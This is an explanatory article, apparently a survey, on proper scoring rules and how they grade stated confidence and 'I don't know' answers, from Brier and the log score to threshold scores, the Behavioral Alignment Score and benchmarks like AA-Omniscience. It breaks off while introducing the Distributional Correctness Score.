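# Scoring probability distributions over answers when "I don't know" is allowed

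## How a probability report is scored, and what makes a score proper

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a set of stated probabilities and the true answer, and returns a number. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and psychologists proposed them in the 1960s for grading examinations. Researchers who train language models have recently started using them to grade the confidence a model states with its answer. A forecaster, a student or a model can put all the probability on one option or spread it over several. Students and models can also decline to answer, and the classical theory of scoring rules has no obvious way to score a refusal.

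### Accuracy and partial knowledge

Suppose two respondents are asked which of Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars has the shortest day. The answer is Jupiter. The first respondent puts 97% on Jupiter and 1% on each of the others. The second puts 26% on Jupiter, 25% on Saturn, 25% on Neptune and 24% on Mars. Accuracy, the most common way of grading such questions, depends only on which option has the highest probability, so both earn one point, even though the first knew the answer and the second was close to guessing blindly. If the second respondent had moved two percentage points from Jupiter to Saturn, she would have lost the point, although her knowledge of planets would have been practically the same.

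Psychologists who worked on testing thought right-or-wrong marking wasted information. In *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, Shuford and Massengill (1966) defined a person's knowledge about a question as their degree of confidence in each possible answer, then asked which strategy earns the most under various marking schemes. Under right-or-wrong marking, the best strategy is to choose the option with the highest confidence and never skip, so the answer doesn't show how confident the student is in each option. They argued that a test which collects probabilities could yield an order of magnitude more information per question, because the response is nearly continuous. However, this estimate describes how much information the response format can carry, and people or models may not hold beliefs fine-grained enough to use all of it.

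The same marking scheme, one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, is now standard for training language models to reason. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that this reward treats a lucky guess the same as a confident correct answer, and an abstention the same as an error.

To do better, a scorer has to ask for the probabilities themselves, and then the respondent may have a reason to misstate them. So the theory separates two things. The *belief*, q, is the set of probabilities that the respondent actually gives to the options. The *report*, r, is the set of probabilities that the respondent hands to the scorer. A scoring rule S assigns the number S(r, i) to the report r when option i is true. Before learning the answer, the respondent can work out the *expected score* of any report, by weighting each possible score by the belief in that option:

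E(r; q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(r, i)

A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every belief q, no report r has a higher expected score than the honest one, r = q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. These definitions come from the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 technical report; published in a journal in 2007), which treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Others, including Brier and Damani et al., reverse the sign of some of the same formulas and write them as penalties.

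The expectation in this definition uses the respondent's own belief. Someone convinced that Mars has the shortest day maximises her expected score by reporting that conviction, but she scores badly once the answer is known. A proper score gives her a reason to report her beliefs honestly, whether or not they are correct.

Accuracy, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, is proper in this sense, but only weakly. For the respondent with the 26/25/25/24 belief, the honest report has an expected score of 0.26, but so does 97/1/1/1 or any other report with Jupiter on top. The score gives her no reason to lie, but also no reason to prefer the honest report to these others.

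### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known strictly proper score came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the United States Weather Bureau about forecasters who studied the scoring system instead of the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", by which he meant forecasting something other than what one thinks will happen. (The honest spreading of probability over several options often goes by the same name, and is a different thing.) His remedy was to ask for probabilities and to penalise the squared distance between them and the outcome. As a reward, the *Brier score* is

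B(r, i) = −Σⱼ (δᵢⱼ − rⱼ)² = 2rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ² − 1

where δᵢⱼ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. It runs from 0, for full probability on the truth, down to −2, for full probability on a wrong answer. Work on language models often uses a shorter form for a single stated confidence c, namely −(c − 1)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. With only two outcomes this is half of Brier's original and runs from 0 to −1, so figures from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.

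The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability reported for the true answer:

L(r, i) = ln rᵢ

Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Its maximum is 0, and it has no finite minimum, because a report that gives the true answer zero probability scores minus infinity.

Applied to the planet question, the formulas give the scores below (own calculation). The last two rows suppose that the answer had been Saturn.

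| Report (Jupiter/Saturn/Neptune/Mars) | True answer | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97/1/1/1 | Jupiter | 1 | −0.001 | −0.03 |
| 26/25/25/24 | Jupiter | 1 | −0.730 | −1.35 |
| 97/1/1/1 | Saturn | 0 | −1.921 | −4.61 |
| 26/25/25/24 | Saturn | 0 | −0.750 | −1.39 |

Under both scores, the confident report does far better when it is right and far worse when it is wrong, while the near-uniform report gets about the same score either way.

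Brier himself did not prove that honesty is always the best policy under his score. He worked through ten forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times. The actual forecasts had a penalty of 0.19. He then considered a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another and so gives the same probability every time, and he stated that the best such forecast is the observed frequency: a constant 30% has a penalty of 0.42, against 0.44 for a constant 20%. The general proof takes only a few lines. Put the formula for B into the expected score. Since the beliefs sum to one, this gives

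E(r; q) = 2Σⱼ qⱼrⱼ − Σⱼ rⱼ² − 1

Now add and subtract Σⱼ qⱼ², and complete the square:

E(r; q) = (Σⱼ qⱼ² − 1) − Σⱼ (rⱼ − qⱼ)²

The first bracket does not contain the report, so the respondent cannot change it. The second term is a sum of squares, which is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. Reporting anything other than the belief therefore lowers the expected score by the squared distance between report and belief. A respondent with the 26/25/25/24 belief expects to score −0.750 by reporting it honestly and −1.422 by bluffing with 97/1/1/1, and the difference of 0.672 is that squared distance (own calculation). For the log score, the corresponding loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/rⱼ), which is also zero only when the report is honest.

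The best report for a given belief is therefore the same under both scores. But properness doesn't determine how to rank reports with different errors, so the two scores can rank the same pair of reports differently. The log score depends only on the probability given to the true answer, while the Brier score also depends on how the rest is spread. Suppose one respondent puts 40% on the truth and 60% on a single wrong answer, and another puts 35% on the truth and divides the other 65% evenly among three wrong answers. The first respondent gets the better log score (−0.92 against −1.05), but the second gets the better Brier score (−0.56 against −0.72), although she gave the truth less probability (own calculation).

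The log score's lack of a lower bound also matters in practice. Damani and colleagues consider a model that gives one answer and states its confidence in it. The model earns a point if the answer is correct, plus a proper score for the confidence. The Brier and log scores both make it optimal to state the confidence honestly, but only the Brier score also makes it optimal to give the likeliest answer. With the single-confidence Brier score, an answer that has probability p of being right, honestly reported, has an expected total of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the likeliest answer. With the log score, the expected total is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected total of −0.19, while an answer the model knows is wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0 (own calculation). Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score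 has both properties, and they extend the result to suitably bounded proper scores.

### The linear score

The *linear score*, S(r, i) = rᵢ, is the probability that the respondent placed on the true answer, so she gets 0.7 points if she put 70% on it. It is the standard example of a rule that looks reasonable but is not proper.

Suppose a respondent believes the two possible answers to a question have probabilities of 70% and 30%. If she reports 70/30, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100/0, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so she does better by claiming a certainty she does not have. Each percentage point she moves from the less likely answer to the more likely one raises her expected score by the same amount, so she should move them all. With any number of options, the best report puts 100% on the most likely answer.

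Under the Brier score, the same bluff lowers her expected score from −0.42 for the honest report to −0.60 for the 100/0 report. Apart from a constant, the Brier score is twice the linear score minus Σⱼ rⱼ², the sum of the squared reported probabilities. This sum grows as the report becomes more concentrated, and its growth exactly offsets the gain from further exaggeration when the report matches the belief.

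Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score fails in the same way for continuous quantities, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability near the peak of their true forecast.

### The general form of a proper score

A geometric test settles whether a scoring rule is proper without trying every possible lie. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest respondent with belief q. With two options, G can be plotted as a curve against belief in the first option, from 0% to 100%. If the report is held fixed while the belief varies, its expected score is an average of its scores under the two options, weighted by the belief, so its graph is a straight line. This line meets the curve where the belief equals the report.

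For the rule to be proper, the line may never rise above the curve, because a point above the curve would be a belief for which this report beats honesty. Each line must therefore touch the curve from below, and a curve that lies on or above all of its tangents is convex: it bends upward. If it has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. Read in the other direction, this becomes a recipe. Choose a convex function G, and define the score as

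S(r, i) = G(r) + gᵢ(r) − Σⱼ rⱼ gⱼ(r)

where gⱼ(r) is the slope of G in the direction of option j (at a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do). Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from technical cases involving infinite values, every proper score has this form and every score of this form is proper. The choice G(r) = Σⱼ rⱼ² − 1 yields the Brier score, and G(r) = Σⱼ rⱼ ln rⱼ yields the log score. Accuracy corresponds to the largest of the probabilities, whose graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. That is convex but not strictly so, which is why accuracy is only weakly proper.

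A score can be improper even if G is convex. Under the linear score, an honest respondent expects Σⱼ qⱼ², which is strictly convex. But the straight line for each report, except an even split, crosses that curve instead of touching it from below. Where the line is above the curve, a respondent with those beliefs expects a higher score from that report than from an honest one.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation of proper scores for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to continuous distributions on the real line in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007. The finite version is named after Leonard Savage, whose 1971 paper used proper scores as a foundation for subjective probability.

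There are infinitely many strictly proper scores because there are infinitely many convex functions. Multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant or adding a fixed number keeps it strictly proper, but other adjustments may not. Meteorologists often report a forecaster's average improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the skill score based on the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

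The theory has a second root in education. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for marking schemes under which a student maximises her expected mark if and only if she reports her honest degrees of belief, which is the definition of strict properness. They derived the necessary and sufficient condition for questions with two possible answers, and a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such schemes. They also found that a minor modification of the scheme suffices for questions where the student has to supply the answer herself. Shuford and Massengill credit four earlier researchers with reaching the idea independently: Masanao Toda in Japan, Thornton Roby in the United States, and van Naerssen and the probabilist Bruno de Finetti in Europe. De Finetti returned to the subject in a 1965 paper on detecting levels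 of partial knowledge about a test item.

### Calibration

A strictly proper score gives a respondent a reason to report her true belief. Whether that belief can be trusted depends on its *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated respondent gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of those answers are right.

No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. If the second respondent says 26% for Jupiter and Jupiter is correct, this does not show that 26% was too low, since answers given 26% ought to be right about a quarter of the time. Testing calibration requires collecting many answers with similar stated probabilities and counting how many are right. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Brier made such a count for 85 rain forecasts. It rained in 7% of the cases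 where forecasters had given rain a probability below 20%, and in only half of those where they had given it 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, but the forecasters needed to adjust the probabilities they stated. Most work on language models measures calibration with expected calibration error, which condenses a count of this kind into one number.

Good calibration is also easy to achieve. The forecaster who said 30% on all ten of Brier's days was perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of them, but didn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecasts lacked *sharpness*, or concentration, which Gneiting and Raftery treat as a property of the forecasts alone. They hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and sharpness, which is why the actual forecasts received a lower penalty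 (0.19) than the constant 30% (0.42).

A model can also be honest but badly calibrated, as when it is overconfident and reports exactly what it believes. A strictly proper score gives it no incentive to misreport, but its average score over many questions will still be poor.

### Declining to answer

Everything so far has assumed that each option in the report could be the true answer, but that assumption fails when a respondent may say "I don't know". The scorer can check a 30% probability on Saturn against the facts about planets. No fact about planets can make "I don't know" the correct answer, so the scorer has no outcome against which to check a 30% probability on it, or a model's outright refusal.

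The definition of properness does not cover "I don't know". The expected score weights each possible outcome by the respondent's belief in it, and "I don't know" is not an outcome, so the belief q has no entry for it that an honest report could match. A refusal could be read as a claim that the respondent's confidence is too low to act on. But the threshold for "too low" depends on how bad an error or a refusal would be, which is determined by how the answer will be used, not by the subject of the question. Right-or-wrong marking settles this by scoring a refusal as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal.

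Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery note that two forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If one model declines the hard questions and another attempts everything, their scores cover different sets unless the scorer assigns a number to each refusal. A threshold score does this with one fixed value each for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The Distributional Correctness Score, proposed in 2025, instead lets a model assign part of its probability to "I don't know" alongside the answers.

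## Scoring the choice between answering and abstaining

Under a threshold score, the respondent reports no probabilities. She either answers or declines, depending on whether she expects a higher score from answering than from declining.

### The threshold score

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. A respondent who believes that her answer has probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That break-even probability is the *confidence threshold*, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a scorer who wants a particular threshold can set the points as follows:

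- right answer: 1
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)
- abstention: 0

The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t. When p equals t, the two choices have the same expected score. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, three points at 0.75, nine at 0.9 and ninety-nine at 0.99. A threshold of zero removes the penalty and turns the score into accuracy. The respondent who gave Jupiter 26% should answer if the threshold is 0.2. She should decline if it is 0.5, because her answer would then have an expected score of −0.48 (own calculation).

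A similar rule holds for other scores. If a right answer scores R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, with W ≤ A < R, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being right is greater than (A − W)/(R − W). Ravikumar (2026) gives this general form in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* and credits the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in automatic recognition.

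Exams with negative marking apply the same rule. If a question has four options and a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, the threshold is 0.25, and blind guessing gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the rest, which gains her a ninth of a mark on average (own calculation). This penalty still rewards guesses based on slight knowledge, so an examiner who wants answers only from students who are fairly sure needs a much larger one.

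### Paying for abstention

A scorer can create the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. The respondent expects p points from answering and t from abstaining, so again she answers when p exceeds t. Multiplying every score in the penalty version by 1 − t and then adding t produces this version. A right answer stays at 1, a wrong answer rises from −t/(1 − t) to 0, and an abstention rises from 0 to t.

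Multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each can't change which choice has the higher expected score, or the order of two models graded at the same threshold. Ravikumar points out that every sensible set of three payoffs reduces in this way to a single number, the threshold.

The resulting scores do look different. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and out of 100 questions a model gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. With penalties, it scores 40 − 3 × 20 = −20 points, or −0.20 per question. With credit for abstentions, it scores 40 + 0.75 × 40 = 70 points, or 0.70 per question, which is less than the 0.75 it would get by declining everything (own calculation). Declining everything scores zero under the penalty version, so it is easier to see that the model did worse than that.

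### Stating the rule in the prompt

A penalty can influence a respondent's choice only if she knows about it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that language models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks reward it. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and gets more than three quarters wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

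Scorers have traditionally applied error penalties after the model has answered, so the model could not take them into account. In a 2025 preprint, and in the 2026 *Nature* article that developed it, Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an *open rubric*. For a threshold of 0.5, the prompt would include the scores, one point for a correct answer and minus one for an incorrect answer, and advice to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be correct. In their experiments they used the version that awards points for abstaining because they consider it easier to understand. A small comparison suggested that models perform about equally well with either wording.

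The argument for telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer is that no single penalty suits every use. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A model given only the question has to assume some penalty, and a wrong assumption can lower its score even if it estimates perfectly how likely its answer is to be correct.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt safeguards against false answers. As a simple safeguard, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt did not state the scoring rule, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4, so a developer who cares about headline accuracy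 would leave it out. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's mean score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9 points). At a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30.

Much of this reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it in the prompt. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to answers given without any rule in the prompt, the safeguard already helped all four models, and it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule mainly helped models without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. Abstaining makes no sense at zero penalty, so the result there is for a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

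Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstained also do not cover an answer that begins with "I would guess". The proposal depends on models following the stated rule, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that small open models barely do.

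### AA-Omniscience

One widely followed benchmark already uses a threshold score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

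Abstentions and partially correct answers score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which includes a general preference for admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't specify the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open by the standard of Kalai and colleagues.

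When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so its index was about −10 (own calculation).

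Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a new version without the easiest questions. It now calls the index the Net Score but uses the same scoring rule. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The Net Score doesn't show how differently these models behave. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about half a point, and Fable would be ahead with any smaller penalty. The tie corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35 (own calculation).

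A high Net Score does not imply the lowest rate of false answers either. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate.

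The benchmark is also one of nine in the company's composite ranking, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, accuracy contributes 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate 5%. This combination has no fixed confidence threshold for answering, because the value of one more answer depends on the model's other answers. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 gains from answering one of the declined questions if it is more than about 67% sure. For a model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 declined, the break-even point is about 48% (own calculation).

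### From one threshold to all of them

The choice between answering and abstaining shows only whether the respondent's confidence is above or below the threshold t. If t is 0.5, a respondent who is 51% sure behaves like one who is 99% sure. Suppose instead that she states her confidence and the scorer counts her answer only if that confidence exceeds t. If she is honest, her expected score is zero for confidence up to t and rises in a straight line above it. This curve is convex but made of straight segments, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Misstating her confidence can't raise her expected score, and lowers it only if the misstatement crosses the threshold.

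The threshold can also change which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's o1-preview came first. At two thirds, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet came first, having answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly but declined 75%. A model that declined every question would have beaten all eight at both thresholds. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds. These scores show how existing answers fare under different penalties for errors, but not how the models would have answered if they had been told the penalties.

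The *Behavioral Alignment Score*, or BAS (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), averages the threshold score over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model gives an answer and its confidence s that the answer is right. For each threshold t, an imagined reader uses the answer if s is at least t and ignores it otherwise, and receives the threshold score for the result.

Suppose ten readers have thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the model states a confidence of 0.7. The seven readers with thresholds up to 0.65 use the answer, and the other three ignore it. If the answer is right, the seven earn one point each, an average of 0.70 over all ten readers. If it is wrong, their losses range from 0.05 points at the lowest threshold to 1.86 points at a threshold of 0.65, and the average score over all ten is −0.50 (own calculation).

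With infinitely many readers, the average becomes an integral. A right answer earns 1 from every reader with a threshold up to s, so its score is

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

For a wrong answer, each of those readers loses t/(1 − t), which is the same as 1/(1 − t) − 1. The score is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

At a confidence of 0.7, these formulas give 0.70 and −0.504, close to the results for ten readers. A model's BAS on a benchmark is its average score over all the questions.

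### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose that the answer has probability p of being right. The expected score of stating confidence s is

p · s + (1 − p)(s + ln(1 − s)) = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

Its derivative with respect to s is

1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (p − s)/(1 − s)

For p below 1, this is positive when s is less than p and negative when s is greater, so the expected score has a single peak at s = p. BAS is therefore strictly proper. If p equals 1, the expected score is s, and the model should state a confidence as close to 1 as the scorer allows.

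The derivative has the same form as the expected threshold score from the start of this section, with s in place of t. Raising the stated confidence slightly adds one more reader, whose threshold is s. If p is greater than s, this reader gains on average from using the answer, so the model should keep raising its confidence. Once s passes p, each additional reader loses on average.

Wu and colleagues define p as the true probability that an answer is correct, so their proof shows that calibrated confidence scores best. If p is instead the model's own estimate of that probability, the same algebra shows that reporting the estimate gives the best expected score, calculated from that estimate.

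A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.339 if it reports 70% confidence. Its expected score falls to 0.209 if it reports 90% and to −0.392 if it reports 99%. Reporting 50% lowers the score much less, to 0.292 (own calculation).

### Bounds and the value of an abstention

A right answer scores its stated confidence, s, so the maximum score is 1. A wrong answer scores at most 0, and its score has no lower limit because ln(1 − s) falls without bound as s approaches 1.

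Both formulas give 0 when confidence is 0. An abstention also scores 0, so a scorer can record it as an answer with confidence 0, without a separate rule.

An honest respondent also never has a negative expected score, because honesty does at least as well as any other report, and stating zero confidence always scores 0. Her expected score is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, rises to 0.153 at p = 0.5 and 0.670 at p = 0.9, and approaches 1 as p does (own calculation). If a model has a clearly negative BAS over many questions, its stated confidences have therefore harmed its readers on average, and they would have done better to ignore it. Wu and colleagues found this for all twelve models they tested on SimpleQA.

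The expected score from honest reporting rises with p, so the model should also give the answer it considers most likely, as it should under the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues.

Under BAS, refusing is never better than answering with an honest low confidence. By refusing, a model loses an expected 0.050 points at 30% confidence and 0.005 at 10% (own calculation). The model only has to report its confidence, and readers decide whether to act on the answer.

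### Weighting the thresholds

BAS counts all thresholds equally, but a scorer could give more weight to some of them. The general formula is clearest if each reader's scores are multiplied by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and an abstention still earns 0. Every reader then sees a difference of exactly one point between a right answer and a wrong one. If w(t) is the weight for threshold t, the scores are

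right: ∫₀ˢ (1 − t) w(t) dt

wrong: −∫₀ˢ t w(t) dt

The derivative of the expected score is (p − s) w(s). If the weight is positive everywhere and the integrals are finite, the expected score again peaks only at s = p, so honest reporting is still optimal. The choice of weight determines how much each misstatement lowers the expected score.

The converse is more surprising. Apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, proper scores for a single confidence are all weighted mixtures of threshold scores. Moon credits this to work by Schervish in 1989 and by Ehm and colleagues in 2016. Three choices of weight produce familiar results (own calculation):

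| Weight w(t) | Right answer | Wrong answer | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − (1 − s)² | −s² | Correctness minus squared error |
| 1/(1 − t) | s | s + ln(1 − s) | BAS |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) | Infinite | ln(1 − s) | None (this is the log score's weight) |

The constant weight gives the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues, so that reward is also an average over readers who can decline to use an answer.

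The log score's weight fails in this construction because it gives too much weight to readers with thresholds close to zero. The integral for a right answer becomes ∫₀ˢ (1/t) dt, which is infinite for any s above zero. The log score avoids this by starting from a score of 0 for a right answer at full confidence and subtracting for every reader whose threshold is above s and who therefore misses the answer, which gives −∫ₛ¹ (1/t) dt = ln s. But then a right answer with zero confidence scores minus infinity, while a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. No finite adjustment can make the two equal, so the log score has no neutral value for a refusal.

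Wu and colleagues also offer weighted versions of BAS for uses where errors are especially harmful. They multiply the original threshold score, without the factor 1 − t, by a positive weight that integrates to 1. With a weight of 2t, which emphasises strict readers, a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −2.00 instead of −1.40. Correctness minus squared error is also a weighted version of BAS, with a weight of 2(1 − t), which emphasises tolerant readers (own calculation).

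The mixture result gives the Brier and log scores a decision-theoretic derivation, although Wu and colleagues' comparison of metrics lists this as something that BAS has and those scores lack. BAS differs from them in its weighting and in its natural zero for abstention, which it shares with correctness minus squared error.

### The cost of a confident error

The weighting makes the most difference for confident mistakes (own calculation):

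| Stated confidence | BAS, right | BAS, wrong | Correctness minus squared error, right | Correctness minus squared error, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.9999 | −0.98 |

Under correctness minus squared error, a wrong answer can never lower the score by more than one point. Under BAS, each additional nine in the stated confidence, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, adds about 2.3 points to the penalty for a wrong answer. This increase comes from the strictest 1% of readers, whose thresholds are above 0.99 and who each lose more than 99 points if the answer is wrong.

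Wu and colleagues defend the steep penalty by arguing that a confident falsehood can do serious harm in fields like medicine. But the penalty has no limit only because of a choice of units. BAS gives every reader one point for a right answer, so strict readers need enormous penalties. The scheme that awards t points for an abstention leads each reader to the same choices but never takes points away. Averaged over the same evenly spread thresholds, it gives one half plus half the difference between correctness and squared error (own calculation). At a single threshold the two schemes are interchangeable, but averaging also requires deciding how much one reader's loss counts against another's gain, which an even spread of thresholds does not settle.

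Even with the steep penalty, a model can be fairly overconfident and still have a positive BAS. If its confidence is always 99%, its average score is positive as long as it is right more than about 79% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, it averages 0.07, whereas it would average 0.48 if its confidence were always 80% (own calculation).

A single error at a confidence of 1 would pull the benchmark average down to minus infinity. Wu and colleagues therefore define confidence as a number below 1, and in practice they lower anything above 0.9999 to that value. The worst possible score for one answer is then −8.21. The cutoff is arbitrary, and it affects the results for models that often claim certainty. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a BAS of 0.08. With a cutoff of 0.999999 it would get −0.38 (own calculation). The same model would appear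 mildly useful or clearly harmful depending on the cutoff, so anyone comparing published BAS figures should check that they use the same one.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Wu and colleagues claim that log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, treats overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically, while BAS penalizes overconfidence more heavily. They support this with two made-up models that each answer one question correctly and one incorrectly. One model reports 99.9% confidence in both answers, and the other reports 0.1%. Both have a log loss of 3.45, but the overconfident model has a BAS of −2.45 and the underconfident model has a BAS of about zero.

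The example shows that the log score gives a right answer at confidence s the same score as a wrong answer at confidence 1 − s, so an error at 99.9% gets the same penalty as a correct answer at 0.1%. BAS does not have this symmetry, because it gives a right answer at low confidence little credit rather than a large penalty.

There is another way to compare the two kinds of misstatement, which is to fix the belief and ask what it costs to overstate or understate it by the same amount. The next table gives the expected loss, relative to honesty, from a misstatement of 20 percentage points (own calculation):

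| Belief | Stated confidence | BAS | Log score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.154 | 0.040 |

Only squared error is symmetric in this sense. The log score penalizes a move towards the nearer extreme more than an equal move away from it, so a respondent who is 70% sure loses more by overstating her confidence, while one who is 30% sure loses more by understating it. Under BAS, overstating is penalized more for every belief, because the weight 1/(1 − t) increases with the threshold. Wu and colleagues are therefore right about BAS, but their claim about log loss is true only in the mirror-image sense of their example. For a model that is more than 50% sure of its answer, log loss also discourages overstatement more than understatement.

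The difference had little effect in the paper's data, where BAS and log loss were highly correlated. Current models are overconfident much more often than underconfident, and the same term, ln(1 − s), dominates both scores for confident errors.

All these scores use only one probability per question. Two models that answer "Jupiter" with 40% confidence get the same score, even if one puts 35% on Saturn and the other spreads the remaining 60% evenly over many answers.

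## Scoring a whole distribution that includes "I don't know"

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) proposes a score that grades how a respondent spreads probability over the possible answers and "I don't know", instead of grading a single stated confidence. If a respondent puts 40% on Jupiter, her score also depends on whether she puts the other 60% on Saturn or on "I don't know".

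Burns works at Aleph Alpha Research, a German AI company's research lab, which has built the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) into its software for testing language models. The lab's *Included Benchmark Tasks* lists DCS as one of two metrics made for tests with an "I don't know" option. The other, the *ternary score*, gives 1 if the most likely response is right, 0 if it is "I don't know" and −1 if it is wrong.

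### The formula

The score of a report is

DCS = (l_c p_c − l_w P_W) · (1 − p_IDK)

where

- p_c is the probability that the report gives to the right answer,
- P_W is the total probability it gives to all the wrong answers,
- p_IDK is the *abstention mass*, the probability it gives to "I don't know",
- l_c and l_w are two weights, which Burns calls *loadings*, for right and wrong answers.

The loadings are fixed by the scorer and are both 1 by default.

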